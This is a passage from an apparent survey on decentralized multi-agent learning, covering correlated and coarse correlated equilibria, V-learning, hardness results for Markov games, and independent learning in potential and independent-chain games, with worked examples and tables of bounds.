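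In *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, Peng and Rubinstein (2023) found a protocol that uses only $(\log N)^{O(1/\epsilon)}$ bits, and the same bound holds for the number of rounds uncoupled learners need. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) contains a very similar algorithm, found independently. For any fixed $\epsilon$, the new protocol is an exponential improvement over the old one, which uses about $N\log N$ bits, and it settled a question that had been open for years. But the exponent grows quickly as $\epsilon$ shrinks. If it were exactly $1/\epsilon$, then at $\epsilon=0.1$ the new protocol would need fewer bits than the old one only for games with more than about $2.4\times10^{15}$ actions (taking logarithms to base 2).

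*Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, November 2026) proves that in the worst case an $\epsilon$-correlated equilibrium must include on the order of $\log^2N/\epsilon^4$ different joint actions, even in zero-sum games. Learners who use the record of play as their equilibrium add at most one joint action per round, so they need at least that many rounds. Halving the error multiplies this minimum by 16, compared with 4 for coarse correlated equilibria. The theorem bounds the size of the equilibrium, though, and players who exchange messages might describe a large one in few bits.

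### Zero-sum and potential games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players need no communication if they know that the game is zero-sum. Each can get the opponent's payoffs by negating its own and compute an equilibrium strategy alone, and any two such strategies form an equilibrium. The zero-sum learners in the earlier sections have slow rates because they don't know their own payoffs in advance.

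For such learners, it makes more sense to count observations than bits. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) counts how often a deterministic algorithm must multiply the payoff table by a mixed strategy. Each multiplication shows what every action would earn against that strategy. For any error up to $\tfrac1{12}$, the number of multiplications must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of actions of the player who has fewer. This bound grows slowly, only doubling when that number rises from a thousand to a million.

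Players in a potential game can reach equilibrium with little communication only if an approximate equilibrium is enough. In these games, when one player switches actions alone, a function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Babichenko describes a protocol in which every player reports whether they could gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching, and then one player who could gain that much switches. Each switch raises the potential by at least $\epsilon$. With $n$ players and payoffs between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most $2n$ in total, so there are at most $2n/\epsilon$ switches. For 30 players with two actions each and $\epsilon=0.1$, the protocol takes at most 600 switches and 18,600 bits.

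Finding an exact equilibrium also takes many bits in potential games. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) proved in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* that it takes at least $N^c$ bits for two players, for some constant $c>0$, and at least $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ bits for $n$ players with two actions each, where $\Omega(\sqrt n)$ means at least a constant times $\sqrt n$. Both bounds hold even if the players may randomise, and even if they tolerate an error that shrinks polynomially with $N$ or exponentially with $n$.

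## Correlated equilibria: when shared randomness is part of the solution

Players can find a correlated equilibrium of a large one-shot game by communicating far fewer bits than they would need to find a Nash equilibrium, but they generally need a common signal to play it. This shared randomness is part of the equilibrium itself, whereas players in the zero-sum algorithms used a shared seed only to time their exploration.

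### A traffic light

Two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait. This is a version of the game of chicken, with driver 1's payoff listed first:

| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes | $-4,\,-4$ | $1,\,0$ |
| Driver 1 waits | $0,\,1$ | $0,\,0$ |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each goes with probability $\tfrac15$. Going is then worth $\tfrac45-\tfrac45=0$, the same as waiting, so both drivers earn 0 on average. They crash in 4% of rounds.

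A traffic light could flip a fair coin and show green to one driver and red to the other. If both obey, they never crash and each earns 0.5 on average. A driver with a green light knows that the other has a red one, so going earns 1 instead of 0, while a driver with a red light would lose 4 by going. Since neither driver gains by disobeying, the light's distribution over joint actions is a correlated equilibrium.

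The drivers can't imitate the light by flipping private coins. If each goes with probability $\tfrac12$, they crash in a quarter of all rounds and lose 0.75 each on average. A correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent is a Nash equilibrium.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it. With two actions per player this makes no difference, so suppose that drivers can also rev their engines while waiting, which costs 0.1 in fuel. A faulty signal gives each driver the right of way 45% of the time and recommends revving to both the remaining 10%. A driver told to rev would rather wait quietly, so this isn't a correlated equilibrium. But obeying earns 0.44 on average, whereas always waiting earns 0 and always going loses 1.25, so neither driver gains by ignoring the signal, and this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

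### The record of play as a signal

In a one-shot game, no-regret learners produce an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium without an external signal. Suppose that after $T$ rounds, one round is drawn uniformly at random and every player repeats its policy from that round. Each player's expected payoff is then its average payoff so far. A player who instead always takes action $a$ gets the average payoff of $a$ against the others' past policies. The second payoff minus the first is the player's average regret for not having played $a$. If no player's average regret exceeds $\epsilon$ for any action, the distribution of past play is an $\epsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

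*Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) calls a correlated equilibrium $T$-sparse if it mixes only $T$ combinations of independent policies. A 1-sparse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

For example, suppose driver 1 went with probability 0.9 and driver 2 with probability 0.1 in half of the past rounds, and these probabilities were swapped in the other half. The drivers chose independently within each round, but over the whole record they crashed 9% of the time, compared with 25% for independent drivers who each go half the time. Each driver earned an average of 0.05 a round. Always waiting would have earned 0 and always going would have lost 1.5, so neither driver has any regret.

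The learners needed no messages or shared seed to reach this equilibrium, because it describes what they have already done. To keep playing it after they stopped learning, they would have to draw the same past round. If they drew separately, each driver would go half the time regardless of what the other did, and both would again lose 0.75.

### A bandit learner for every state and step

One could apply the same argument to a Markov game by treating each complete policy as a single action. But even with only ten steps, ten states and two actions, a player has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies.

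Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, broke the problem into small pieces instead. The game runs in episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and rewards between 0 and 1. Each player has a separate bandit learner for every state and step, along with an estimate $V_h(s)$ of what it can still earn from state $s$ at step $h$. All estimates start at their maximum, $H+1-h$. On its $t$-th visit to state $s$ at step $h$, the player does the following:

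1. It draws an action from the policy of the bandit learner for $(s,h)$ and observes its own reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It updates a running average,
$$\tilde V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\tilde V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$
3. It sets $V_h(s)$ to this average, or to $H+1-h$ if the average is larger.
4. It reports a loss of $\big(H-r-V_{h+1}(s')\big)/H$ for the chosen action to the bandit learner, which then adjusts its policy.

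The bonus $\beta_t$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, makes the estimates for rarely visited states optimistic, so the players keep returning to them until they have enough data. The step size favours recent visits, because older ones relied on worse estimates of the next state. With $H=10$, the hundredth visit gets a weight of 0.1, ten times its weight in a plain average.

The bandit learners' regret guarantee holds whatever the other players do, so nobody needs to see anyone else's actions. It also explains the method's low cost. Earlier methods estimated a value for every joint action, and ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. In V-learning, a player only has to try its own ten actions often enough. Ignoring logarithms, the number of episodes is of order

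$$\frac{H^5S\max_iA_i}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $A_i$ is the number of player $i$'s actions. The number of players enters only through a logarithm. The best earlier bound for many players, from a centralised method, contained the product of all the $A_i$. To reach a correlated equilibrium instead of a coarse one, players use bandit learners that also keep regret low against replacing one action with another, which multiplies the cost by a further $\max_iA_i$.

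### Looking up the same past episode

Training is fully decentralised, but the players can't carry out the learned policy separately. Jin and colleagues define this policy by a procedure that retraces the learning history. Suppose episodes have two steps, and all players have drawn episode 700 using a shared seed. They start in a state they had visited at step 1 in three earlier episodes, 40, 310 and 650. They draw one of these episodes with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the weights from the value update. If they draw 310, every player uses its own step-1 policy from that episode. At step 2 they draw again, this time from their visits to the new state before episode 310.

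The players have to go back to earlier episodes like this because their value estimates were built up in the same way. In episode 310, each player judged its first action using its estimate of the next state's value, which came from still earlier episodes. If one player used episode 310 while another used episode 650, each would face policies that its own policy had not adapted to, like the drivers with separate draws.

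Jin and colleagues count broadcasting the seed before execution as one round of communication. With ten million training episodes and ten steps per episode, playing one episode uses at most a few hundred random bits. The players also have to store their past policies.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the same training leads to a Nash equilibrium, and the players can make their random draws separately. Another version produces final policies that depend only on the state and step, but the players must tell each other at the end when they last updated certain values.

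Mao and Başar (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, independently developed a similar algorithm that uses a stabilised form of mirror descent as the bandit learner. They describe each player as "completely oblivious to the presence of others". This is true during training, but to play the resulting equilibrium, the players must use the same randomly drawn index to past episodes. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021), another parallel work, covers both correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. Compared with Jin and colleagues' bounds, Mao and Başar's requires a factor of $H$ more episodes for coarse correlated equilibria, and the other paper's requires a factor of $H$ more for correlated equilibria.

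### Policies that depend only on the state

Players in V-learning must remember which past episode they are in as they move from one step to the next. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) asked whether players can learn Markov policies, in which everyone's action depends only on the current state, the step and fresh random draws.

If the policy must also be stationary, meaning the same at every step of an endless discounted game, an equilibrium probably can't be computed efficiently. Even with two players and a discount factor of $\tfrac12$, finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD. The proof uses games in which only one player acts in each state. A common signal is useless in these games because no one else is acting in the current state and a stationary Markov policy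 can't depend on earlier signals, so the coarse correlated equilibria are Nash equilibria.

If the policy may change from step to step, the players can learn it with the SPoCMAR algorithm. It works in stages, each going backwards from the last step to the first. At each step, the players run new bandit learners, using the values already computed for later steps. To follow the resulting policy in a state, they pick one of the visits to that state at random and repeat the joint action from that visit. Because the later values stay fixed, the players don't need to remember which episode they picked before.

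The players need common random bits during learning as well as afterwards. To learn about step 8, for example, they have to reach the relevant states at that step. They get there with policies from earlier stages, which also involve picking a past visit at random. The players must also know the number of players, states, actions and steps, the target accuracy and the allowed failure probability, so that they all compute the same stage lengths. Everyone sees the states, so they can agree on when to stop without exchanging messages.

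The table compares these methods for ten players with ten actions each, ten states, ten steps and an error of 1 out of a possible total reward of 10. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Equilibrium | Episodes | When players need common random bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Coarse correlated | $10^7$ | When playing the learned policy |
| Jin and colleagues | Correlated | $10^8$ | When playing the learned policy |
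| Mao and Başar | Coarse correlated | $10^8$ | When playing the learned policy |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Coarse correlated, Markov | $10^{14}$ | During learning and when playing the learned policy |

By the same arithmetic, SPoCMAR uses about $10^{11}$ common random bits during learning. In practice, the players could generate them all from one short seed.

### Why the learning phase can't replace the seed

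In a one-shot game, the record of play is an equilibrium. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) showed in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that this is almost certainly not true of V-learning's training phase. If it were, the learners would not need a shared seed.

Let $\sigma^{(t)}$ be the policies that the players use in episode $t$. Player $i$'s regret is

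$$\mathrm{Reg}_{i,T}=\max_{\sigma_i}\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(V_i^{\sigma_i\times\sigma^{(t)}_{-i}}-V_i^{\sigma^{(t)}}\Big),$$

where $\sigma_i$ ranges over all policies, including those that react to everything the player has seen in the episode. The theorem concerns two-player games and lists $\sigma^{(1)},\dots,\sigma^{(T)}$ of Markov policies in which the players randomise independently. Suppose an algorithm could take any such game and produce, in polynomial time, a list with low regret for both players. Then every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm. The list may be as long as any fixed power of the game's size, and "low" means an average regret that shrinks like a small power of it.

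The crossing example shows why. Suppose the drivers meet 100 times per episode and use the earlier record, so that in each episode one driver goes with probability 0.9 at every meeting and the other with probability 0.1. This was a coarse correlated equilibrium of a single meeting, but in the longer game a driver can watch before deciding. After three meetings, a driver who guesses the other's policy from its most frequent action is right 97% of the time. The best response is to wait if the other driver usually goes, which earns 0, and to go if the other usually waits, which earns 0.5. These payoffs average 0.25 per meeting, compared with 0.05 for sticking to the record.

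Foster and colleagues turn this into a proof by building a Markov game that repeats a given matrix game many times. A deviating player can use a standard forecasting method to predict the opponent's current policy in most steps. The number of steps this takes grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so unless the list is exponentially long, most of the episode remains for exploiting the opponent. The list can be an equilibrium only if there is nothing to exploit, so the players must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game at some step of some episode. Checking every entry of the list then finds this near-equilibrium. An algorithm that produced the list quickly could therefore be used to find Nash equilibria quickly.

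The argument applies however the list was produced. Even an operator who knows every payoff and chooses all the players' policies faces the same difficulty if the players randomise independently within each episode. Letting the players share random draws removes the difficulty. They can then train with V-learning for the first $T^{2/3}$ episodes and use the learned policy with a shared seed for the rest, which keeps total regret at order $T^{2/3}$.

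This also explains how V-learning can succeed. Its learned policy is a mixture of independent policies too, but a very large one, because the seed selects a past episode again at every step. Foster and colleagues show that $K$ training episodes allow up to $K^{KHS+1}$ combinations. For ten million episodes, ten steps and ten states, that number has about seven billion digits. A deviator who watches the other players can't learn enough about their next policies to gain more than $\epsilon$.

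Players whose policies have memory can punish a deviator later in the episode, so the hardness proof has to prevent such punishment. Foster and colleagues add a third player, an adviser, who names one of the other two and suggests an action. The adviser earns whatever the named player would have gained by taking the suggestion. It can always guarantee itself at least 0, so threats against it don't work. It remained open whether the problem is also hard for two players with memory. It may not be, because threats make Nash equilibria easy to compute in repeated two-player games.

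Another option is to weaken the definition of regret. A 2022 algorithm by Erez and colleagues lets players learn independently with low regret, if regret is measured only against fixed Markov policies. This can be a poor standard. Suppose an opponent picks one of two actions at random and then repeats it. You earn $\tfrac12$ if its first action is action 1, and another $\tfrac12$ if you match its second action. A Markov policy earns $\tfrac12$ on average, whereas a player who remembers its first reward can always match the second action and earns $\tfrac34$ on average.

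### Doing without the seed anyway

Foster and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out slow learning. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) found a method whose record of play is itself a coarse correlated equilibrium, even against players who deviate based on past play. The players don't share any random bits.

All players use an optimistic update, but they learn more slowly at earlier steps of the episode. With two steps and ten million episodes, the learning rate is a thousand times smaller at step 1 than at step 2. The policies at step 1 affect which situations come up at step 2, so if they changed quickly, a learner at step 2 would keep facing a different mix of situations.

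The error after $T$ episodes is of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. Reducing it tenfold takes about 200 times as many episodes when $H=2$, but 20 billion times as many when $H=10$. In a discounted game, the players can ignore rewards far in the future, so the number of steps that matter grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, and the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial, between polynomial and exponential. But for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, 51 steps matter, and the bound exceeds $10^{66}$ episodes even with its constant set to 1.

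These results assume that after each episode the players learn the exact value of each of their actions in every state. In the version for players who see only their own experience, each player keeps its policy fixed for a block of $B$ episodes, and every state must be reached with at least some minimum probability. Yorulmaz and colleagues call their players radically uncoupled, but in this version the players must follow a common block schedule, so they aren't fully independent. In simulations with blocks of 500 episodes, the players' average gain from deviating fell over 500,000 episodes in all four small games tested.

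Other recent work keeps the common signal or restricts the game. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) defines its equilibrium through one random draw that all players share for a whole episode, and assumes each player can compute its own value function. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to games where a player's reward depends only on its own action and a summary of the others' actions, such as total traffic on a road. Its bound on the number of episodes has the same form as the one Jin and colleagues proved for all games, so the extra structure doesn't improve the rate. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (November 2026) studies learning from aggregate feedback when players don't see each other's individual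 actions, rewards or policies and don't communicate while learning.

### What the hardness results assume

Most of these hardness results depend on unproved assumptions about computation, some stronger than others. In the table, "short list" means a list of polynomial length unless stated otherwise, and RP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

| Source | What is hard to find | Assumption |
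|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Stationary equilibrium with constant error from every state | PPAD ≠ P |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Stationary equilibrium from the starting states only, error of order $1/S$ | PPAD ≠ P |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | The same with constant error | PPAD ≠ P and the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture |
| Foster and colleagues | Short list of Markov policies, two players | PPAD ≠ P |
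| Foster and colleagues | Short list of policies with memory, three players | PPAD is not contained in RP |
| Foster and colleagues | List of Markov policies with constant error, even if somewhat longer than polynomial | Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD |
| Foster and colleagues | Low-regret list in an unknown game with $m$ players, using fewer than $2^{\Omega(m)}$ queries | None |
| Yorulmaz and colleagues | Short list in a discounted game with polynomially small error | Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD |

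The "PCP for PPAD" conjecture is that a certain PPAD-complete problem about circuits stays hard even if a solution is allowed to violate a small constant fraction of the constraints.

The two results that use the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD can no longer rely on it, at least in its strict form. The original hypothesis said that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Yorulmaz and colleagues' paper, which appeared a month earlier, assumes the version for PPAD, which makes the same claim about finding the end of a path that two circuits describe. The conditions for a solution can be written as a 3-SAT formula of proportional size, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT also finds the end of the path faster, and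 the strict version for PPAD is false too. A weaker version, which allows logarithmic factors in the exponent, would also be enough for both results, but whether it still holds depends on how fast the new 3-SAT algorithms are. The refutation doesn't affect PPAD ≠ P, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far from polynomial.

Yorulmaz and colleagues can't replace their assumption with PPAD ≠ P. In a discounted game, only a logarithmic number of steps matters at polynomially small error. In so few steps, a deviator can exploit the other player only if play in the underlying matrix game is a constant amount away from equilibrium. The proof therefore works only if constant-error Nash equilibria are hard to find in two-player games. A quasi-polynomial algorithm exists for that problem, so it is unlikely to be as hard as the hardest problems in PPAD. If the weaker version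 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD is false, it is again an open question whether players can efficiently learn a coarse correlated equilibrium of a discounted game without a common signal.

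## Potential games and separate state chains: where independent learning works

The hardness results for general games are worst-case results, and some classes of games avoid them. Independent learners reach a Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games because the players' incentives are closely aligned. In games with independent chains, each player controls its own state, so it can learn without seeing the other players' states or actions.

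### One hill for all players

A Markov game is a potential game if a single function $\Phi$ of everyone's policies tracks each player's gain from changing its own policy:

$$V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}).$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, and the equation must hold for every player, every starting state and every pair of policies.

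Suppose two drivers each choose between a main road and a side road. A driver alone on the main road earns 3, and one alone on the side road earns 2. If they share the main road they earn 1 each, and if they share the side road they earn 0. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that drivers 1 and 2 take the main road. The potential and driver 1's payoff are then

$$\Phi=2+3p+3q-4pq,\qquad V_1=3p+2q-4pq=\Phi-q-2.$$

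Driver 1 has no influence on the term $-q-2$, so the slope of its own payoff in $p$ is the slope of $\Phi$, namely $3-4q$. The slope for driver 2 is $3-4p$. When both drivers follow their own slopes, they jointly climb $\Phi$, although neither needs to know that it exists. With a step size of 0.1, starting from $p=0.6$ and $q=0.5$:

| Updates | $p$ | $q$ | Potential | Driver 1 earns | Driver 2 earns |
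|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 4.10 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.560 | 4.21 | 1.65 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.570 | 4.32 | 1.75 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.466 | 4.53 | 2.07 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Driver 2's payoff dips because driver 1 is crowding the main road. The potential still rises, since it measures only what players gain from their own changes.

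*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to prove convergence. When all players take gradient steps simultaneously, they perform gradient ascent on $\Phi$. If the steps are small enough, the players need about $1/\epsilon^2$ updates to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero. At such a point, each player's policy is nearly a best response to the others' policies, so the players are close to equilibrium.

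If players must estimate the slopes from experience, the bound rises to about $1/\epsilon^6$ updates. Each player forms its estimate by multiplying its total reward in an episode by a term that measures how changes to its policy would affect the probability of the actions it chose. All players mix in some random actions, which keeps the noise in these estimates bounded.

*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) addresses games with many states. The ordinary gradient is proportional to how often play visits a state, so a player's policy changes a hundred times more slowly in a state that accounts for 1% of play than in one that accounts for nearly all of it. The players in this paper leave that factor out of their updates. With exact values, the bound is again $1/\epsilon^2$ updates, but it does not explicitly depend on the number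 of states. With sampled rewards and a linear formula for the values instead of a table, the bound is $1/\epsilon^5$ samples. For $\epsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, that is $10^{10}$ samples, compared with $10^{12}$ for the earlier sampled bound.

The word "explicit" matters because bounds of this kind usually contain a mismatch coefficient, which measures how much more often some policy visits a state than play starts there. If play starts in one of 1,000 states chosen uniformly at random, the coefficient can be as large as 1,000.

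### Step sizes, timing and the number of players

The drivers share a step size and update at the same time. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.1, they can keep switching roads together forever. If both start by choosing the main road with probability one half, both slopes are 1, so both move to choosing it with probability 1. The slopes are then $-1$, so both switch to the side road, then back to the main road, and the cycle repeats. Each driver's move would have been an improvement if the other driver had not moved too.

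The risk of growing oscillations rises with the number of players. Suppose there are $n$ drivers, and the main road's advantage to each driver falls by 4 for every other driver who takes it. If all drivers are off a mixed equilibrium by the same small amount $d$, one update changes this amount to $\big(1-4\eta(n-1)\big)d$. To avoid growing oscillations, they need $\eta<\frac{1}{2(n-1)}$, which is 0.5 for two drivers and 0.005 for 101. Smaller steps mean more updates, but the number of updates grows far more slowly than exponentially with the number of players. Ding and colleagues give this slower growth as a main attraction of independent learning.

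The step sizes don't have to be equal. If the steps $\eta_i$ are small and no policy is at the boundary of its feasible set, one update raises $\Phi$ by roughly $\sum_i\eta_i\|\nabla_i\Phi\|^2$, which is never negative. Leonardos and colleagues extend their result to weighted potential games, where each player's gain is a fixed multiple of the change in $\Phi$. Unequal step sizes have the same effect as these multiples.

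Unequal steps can change which equilibrium the players reach. If driver 1 keeps its step of 0.1 and driver 2 uses 0.01, driver 1 still gets the main road, but after about 55 updates instead of 10. If driver 2 has the larger step, it gets the main road, even though driver 1 started with the higher probability. The proof for the zero-sum method of Daskalakis and colleagues needed unequal steps, whereas here they only affect which player gets the better outcome.

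The drivers don't need to update at the same moment either, since they could take turns, as the players do in Babichenko's protocol. But when players learn from samples, they must keep their policies fixed for a whole episode, and the restart of the game serves as their common clock.

The players may not need to know what kind of game they are in. Wei and colleagues proved that the optimistic method with a slow critic converges in zero-sum games, and Ding and colleagues show that it also finds equilibria in Markov games with a common reward. The result does not extend to all potential games.

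### How rare exact potentials are

In a game with a potential, the gains from changes around any closed loop must sum to zero. Matching pennies has no potential, because the players can keep making profitable switches in a cycle. The gains over one round of that cycle add up to 8, while $\Phi$ would have to return to its starting value. Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium, so their result also rules it out.

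A Markov game may not be a potential game even if each of its states is one. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails in a first state that gives no reward. If their choices match, they move to a state that rewards player 1 forever, and otherwise to one that rewards player 2 forever. The current rewards in each state don't depend on anyone's action, so each state is trivially a potential game, but the whole game is matching pennies with delayed rewards. Leonardos and colleagues construct such examples for both competitive and cooperative settings, and also find Markov potential games that contain zero-sum states. One sufficient condition for a Markov game to be a potential game is that every state is a potential game and the players' actions don't affect which state comes next, but that effect is much of what makes Markov games interesting.

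### Games that are almost potential games

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) relaxes the definition of a potential game by letting a player's gain and the change in the potential differ by up to $\alpha$. Every game qualifies for a large enough $\alpha$, and $\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ always suffices when costs are between 0 and 1. Repeated matching pennies needs exactly this value, so by this measure it is as far from a potential game as possible.

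Every player sees the common state, its own action and its own cost. In each state it does the following:

1. It draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi$ and obtains a number $g$ between $-1$ and 1 that indicates how costly the action was.
2. It estimates how much worse each action is than its current policy:
$$\hat A(a)=g\Big(\frac{\mathbf 1[a_t=a]}{\pi(a)}-1\Big).$$
3. It averages such estimates into $r(a)$, limits their size, and updates
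$$\pi(a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{\frac{\zeta}{|\mathcal A|},\;\lambda\,\pi(a)\,e^{-\eta r(a)/(1-\gamma)}\Big\}.$$

The last step is multiplicative weights with a minimum probability, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

In the episodic version, all players keep their policies fixed until they have visited every state a set number of times. Everyone sees the state and can count the visits, so they don't need a signal to end the episode. The Nash gap is the most any one player could gain by deviating. With high probability, its average over $T$ episodes is of order $T^{-1/4}$, plus some errors that do not shrink as $T$ grows. Episodes get longer as the target gets stricter, so the rate over $N$ time steps is $N^{-1/6}$.

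In the fully online version, the players never freeze their policies. After every step, they add one new estimate to a running average for the current state and update their policies in that state only. Between visits to a state, the players' behaviour in other states changes, so the average is always slightly out of date. The policies must therefore change slowly compared with the average. The rate falls to $N^{-2/15}$, and reducing the shrinking part of the error to 0.01 takes $10^{15}$ steps instead of $10^{12}$, ignoring constants.

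Etesami calls this version asynchronous, but the word refers to the states. The players all update at the same time and in the same state, with common step sizes.

The permanent errors limit these guarantees more than the rates do. One source is the number $g$, which should reflect an action's effect on future costs as well as its immediate cost. The general theorem assumes that players can obtain such a number with limited bias. If a player simply uses its immediate cost, the bias is at most

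$$D=\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\delta$ is the most that one player's action can change the probabilities of the next state. In the episodic theorem, a bias of $L$ leaves a permanent error of order $L^{2/3}$.

Another permanent error is of order $\alpha^{1/6}$, which shrinks very slowly as $\alpha$ decreases. With ten players and ten actions each, $\alpha$ must be below roughly $10^{-5}$ for the bound to improve on the trivial one. A third error, of order $\frac{D(1+D)}{1-\gamma}$, remains even in an exact potential game with perfect estimates. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$ it is about 1, while the largest possible gap is 10. For $\delta=0.1$ it is 17, which makes the bound trivial. The earlier theorems for exact potential games have no such error, but Etesami's bounds have the advantage of containing no mismatch coefficient.

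With one choice of settings, the part of the error that shrinks with more episodes in the episodic version is of order $n^{2/3}T^{-1/6}$ for $n$ players and $T$ episodes. Keeping this part the same size with ten times as many players takes up to 10,000 times as many episodes.

The guarantees are most useful when each player barely affects the state. Etesami applies them to congestion games in which each road or machine has its own changing condition. For instance, job owners choosing between machines can learn from their own delays, without a central scheduler. The permanent errors go to zero as the influence of the players' choices on these conditions goes to zero.

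### Players with separate states

*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) builds on this work, but drops the assumption that the game has a potential and restricts the states instead. Each player has its own state, and its next state depends only on its own current state and action. Rewards may depend on everyone's states and actions in any way. For example, households might each manage a battery while the price of electricity depends on their total demand. A household sees its own battery level, consumption and reward, but doesn't know how its choices will affect its battery level.

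Because the chains are independent, a player can describe its policy by its occupancy measure, the long-run share of time it spends on each combination of state, action and next state. If the others keep their policies, the player's long-run average reward is linear in these shares. The Markov game thus becomes a one-shot game in which every player picks a point from a set of feasible shares. A player who doesn't know its own chain doesn't know this set either, so it has to learn the set while playing. At every step, each player does the following:

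1. It acts according to its current shares and receives a reward.
2. It estimates what the current combination of state and action is worth by dividing the reward by the share of time it assigns to that combination, much as other bandit learners divide by an action's probability.
3. It records the transition. When the number of visits to the combination reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it recalculates which transition probabilities are plausible.
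4. It moves its shares in the direction of the estimate, then returns to the nearest point that is feasible under plausible probabilities and gives every combination at least a minimum share.

An earlier method by Qin and Etesami froze policies while the players gathered data, and used a signal to end each episode for everyone. The new method has no episodes for covering all states, no initial waiting period and no signals. It doesn't need them because it changes policies in small steps. A player's policy hardly changes in the time its chain takes to become nearly independent of its starting state, so the data are almost the same as if the policy had been frozen. Recalculating the plausible probabilities can change the policy more, but a player does this only 20 times in the first million visits to a combination, and the players don't need to do it at the same time.

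The first guarantee holds for any rewards. With high probability, each player's average regret against the best fixed stationary policy falls like $T^{-1/2}$, up to a permanent error from the minimum shares. The record of play is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This is consistent with the hardness result of Foster and colleagues, in which a deviating player could watch the others and react. Here, a deviating player must choose one stationary policy that responds only to its own state.

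The bound depends on the size of each player's own chain, so the players never have to cover all the joint states, of which there are ten billion for ten households with ten battery levels each. The leading constant grows in proportion to $n$, so ten times as many players need about 100 times as many steps. With ten states, two actions, a minimum share of 0.01 and 50 steps for a player to visit all of its own states, the theorem applies only after at least $3\times10^{20}$ steps.

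The second guarantee is that the current policies themselves converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but it has no rate and needs an extra condition, variational stability. Write $g_i$ for the vector of slopes of player $i$'s reward and $q_i$ for its shares. The game must have a single equilibrium $q^\star$ with

$$\sum_i\big\langle g_i(q_{-i}),\,q_i^\star-q_i\big\rangle>0\quad\text{for all feasible }q\ne q^\star.$$

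The players' own incentives, added together, must always point towards the equilibrium. Matching pennies fails this condition because the sum is zero everywhere, and the two drivers' game fails it because it has three equilibria. The condition excludes every equilibrium that requires a player to be indifferent between policies, because if only player $i$ deviates, the other terms vanish, so player $i$ must lose strictly by any change. A game in which everyone has one clearly best action would qualify, but such games are among the easiest to learn.

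The players share no messages, seed or schedule, so they are fully independent learners in the sense used here. Their common parameters are the step sizes, the number of players, and the largest numbers of states and actions. The basic version also uses a known horizon, but shrinking step sizes can remove the need for it.

The assumptions about the chains are harder to meet than they look, and two of Etesami's own applications, household batteries and robots, can violate them. A player must keep visiting all of its states under every stationary policy, but a household that never uses electricity would keep its battery full forever. The distributions from any two starting states must also move closer together at every step. A robot that moves one square at a time violates this, because it can't reach the same square in one step from opposite corners. The minimum shares keep players away from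 the worst policies, and Etesami suggests that weaker assumptions may be enough for other algorithms. Radio transmitters, a third application, have independent chains only if packets lost to interference aren't sent again, because resending makes one sender's queue depend on what the others transmit.

### Reaching a poor equilibrium

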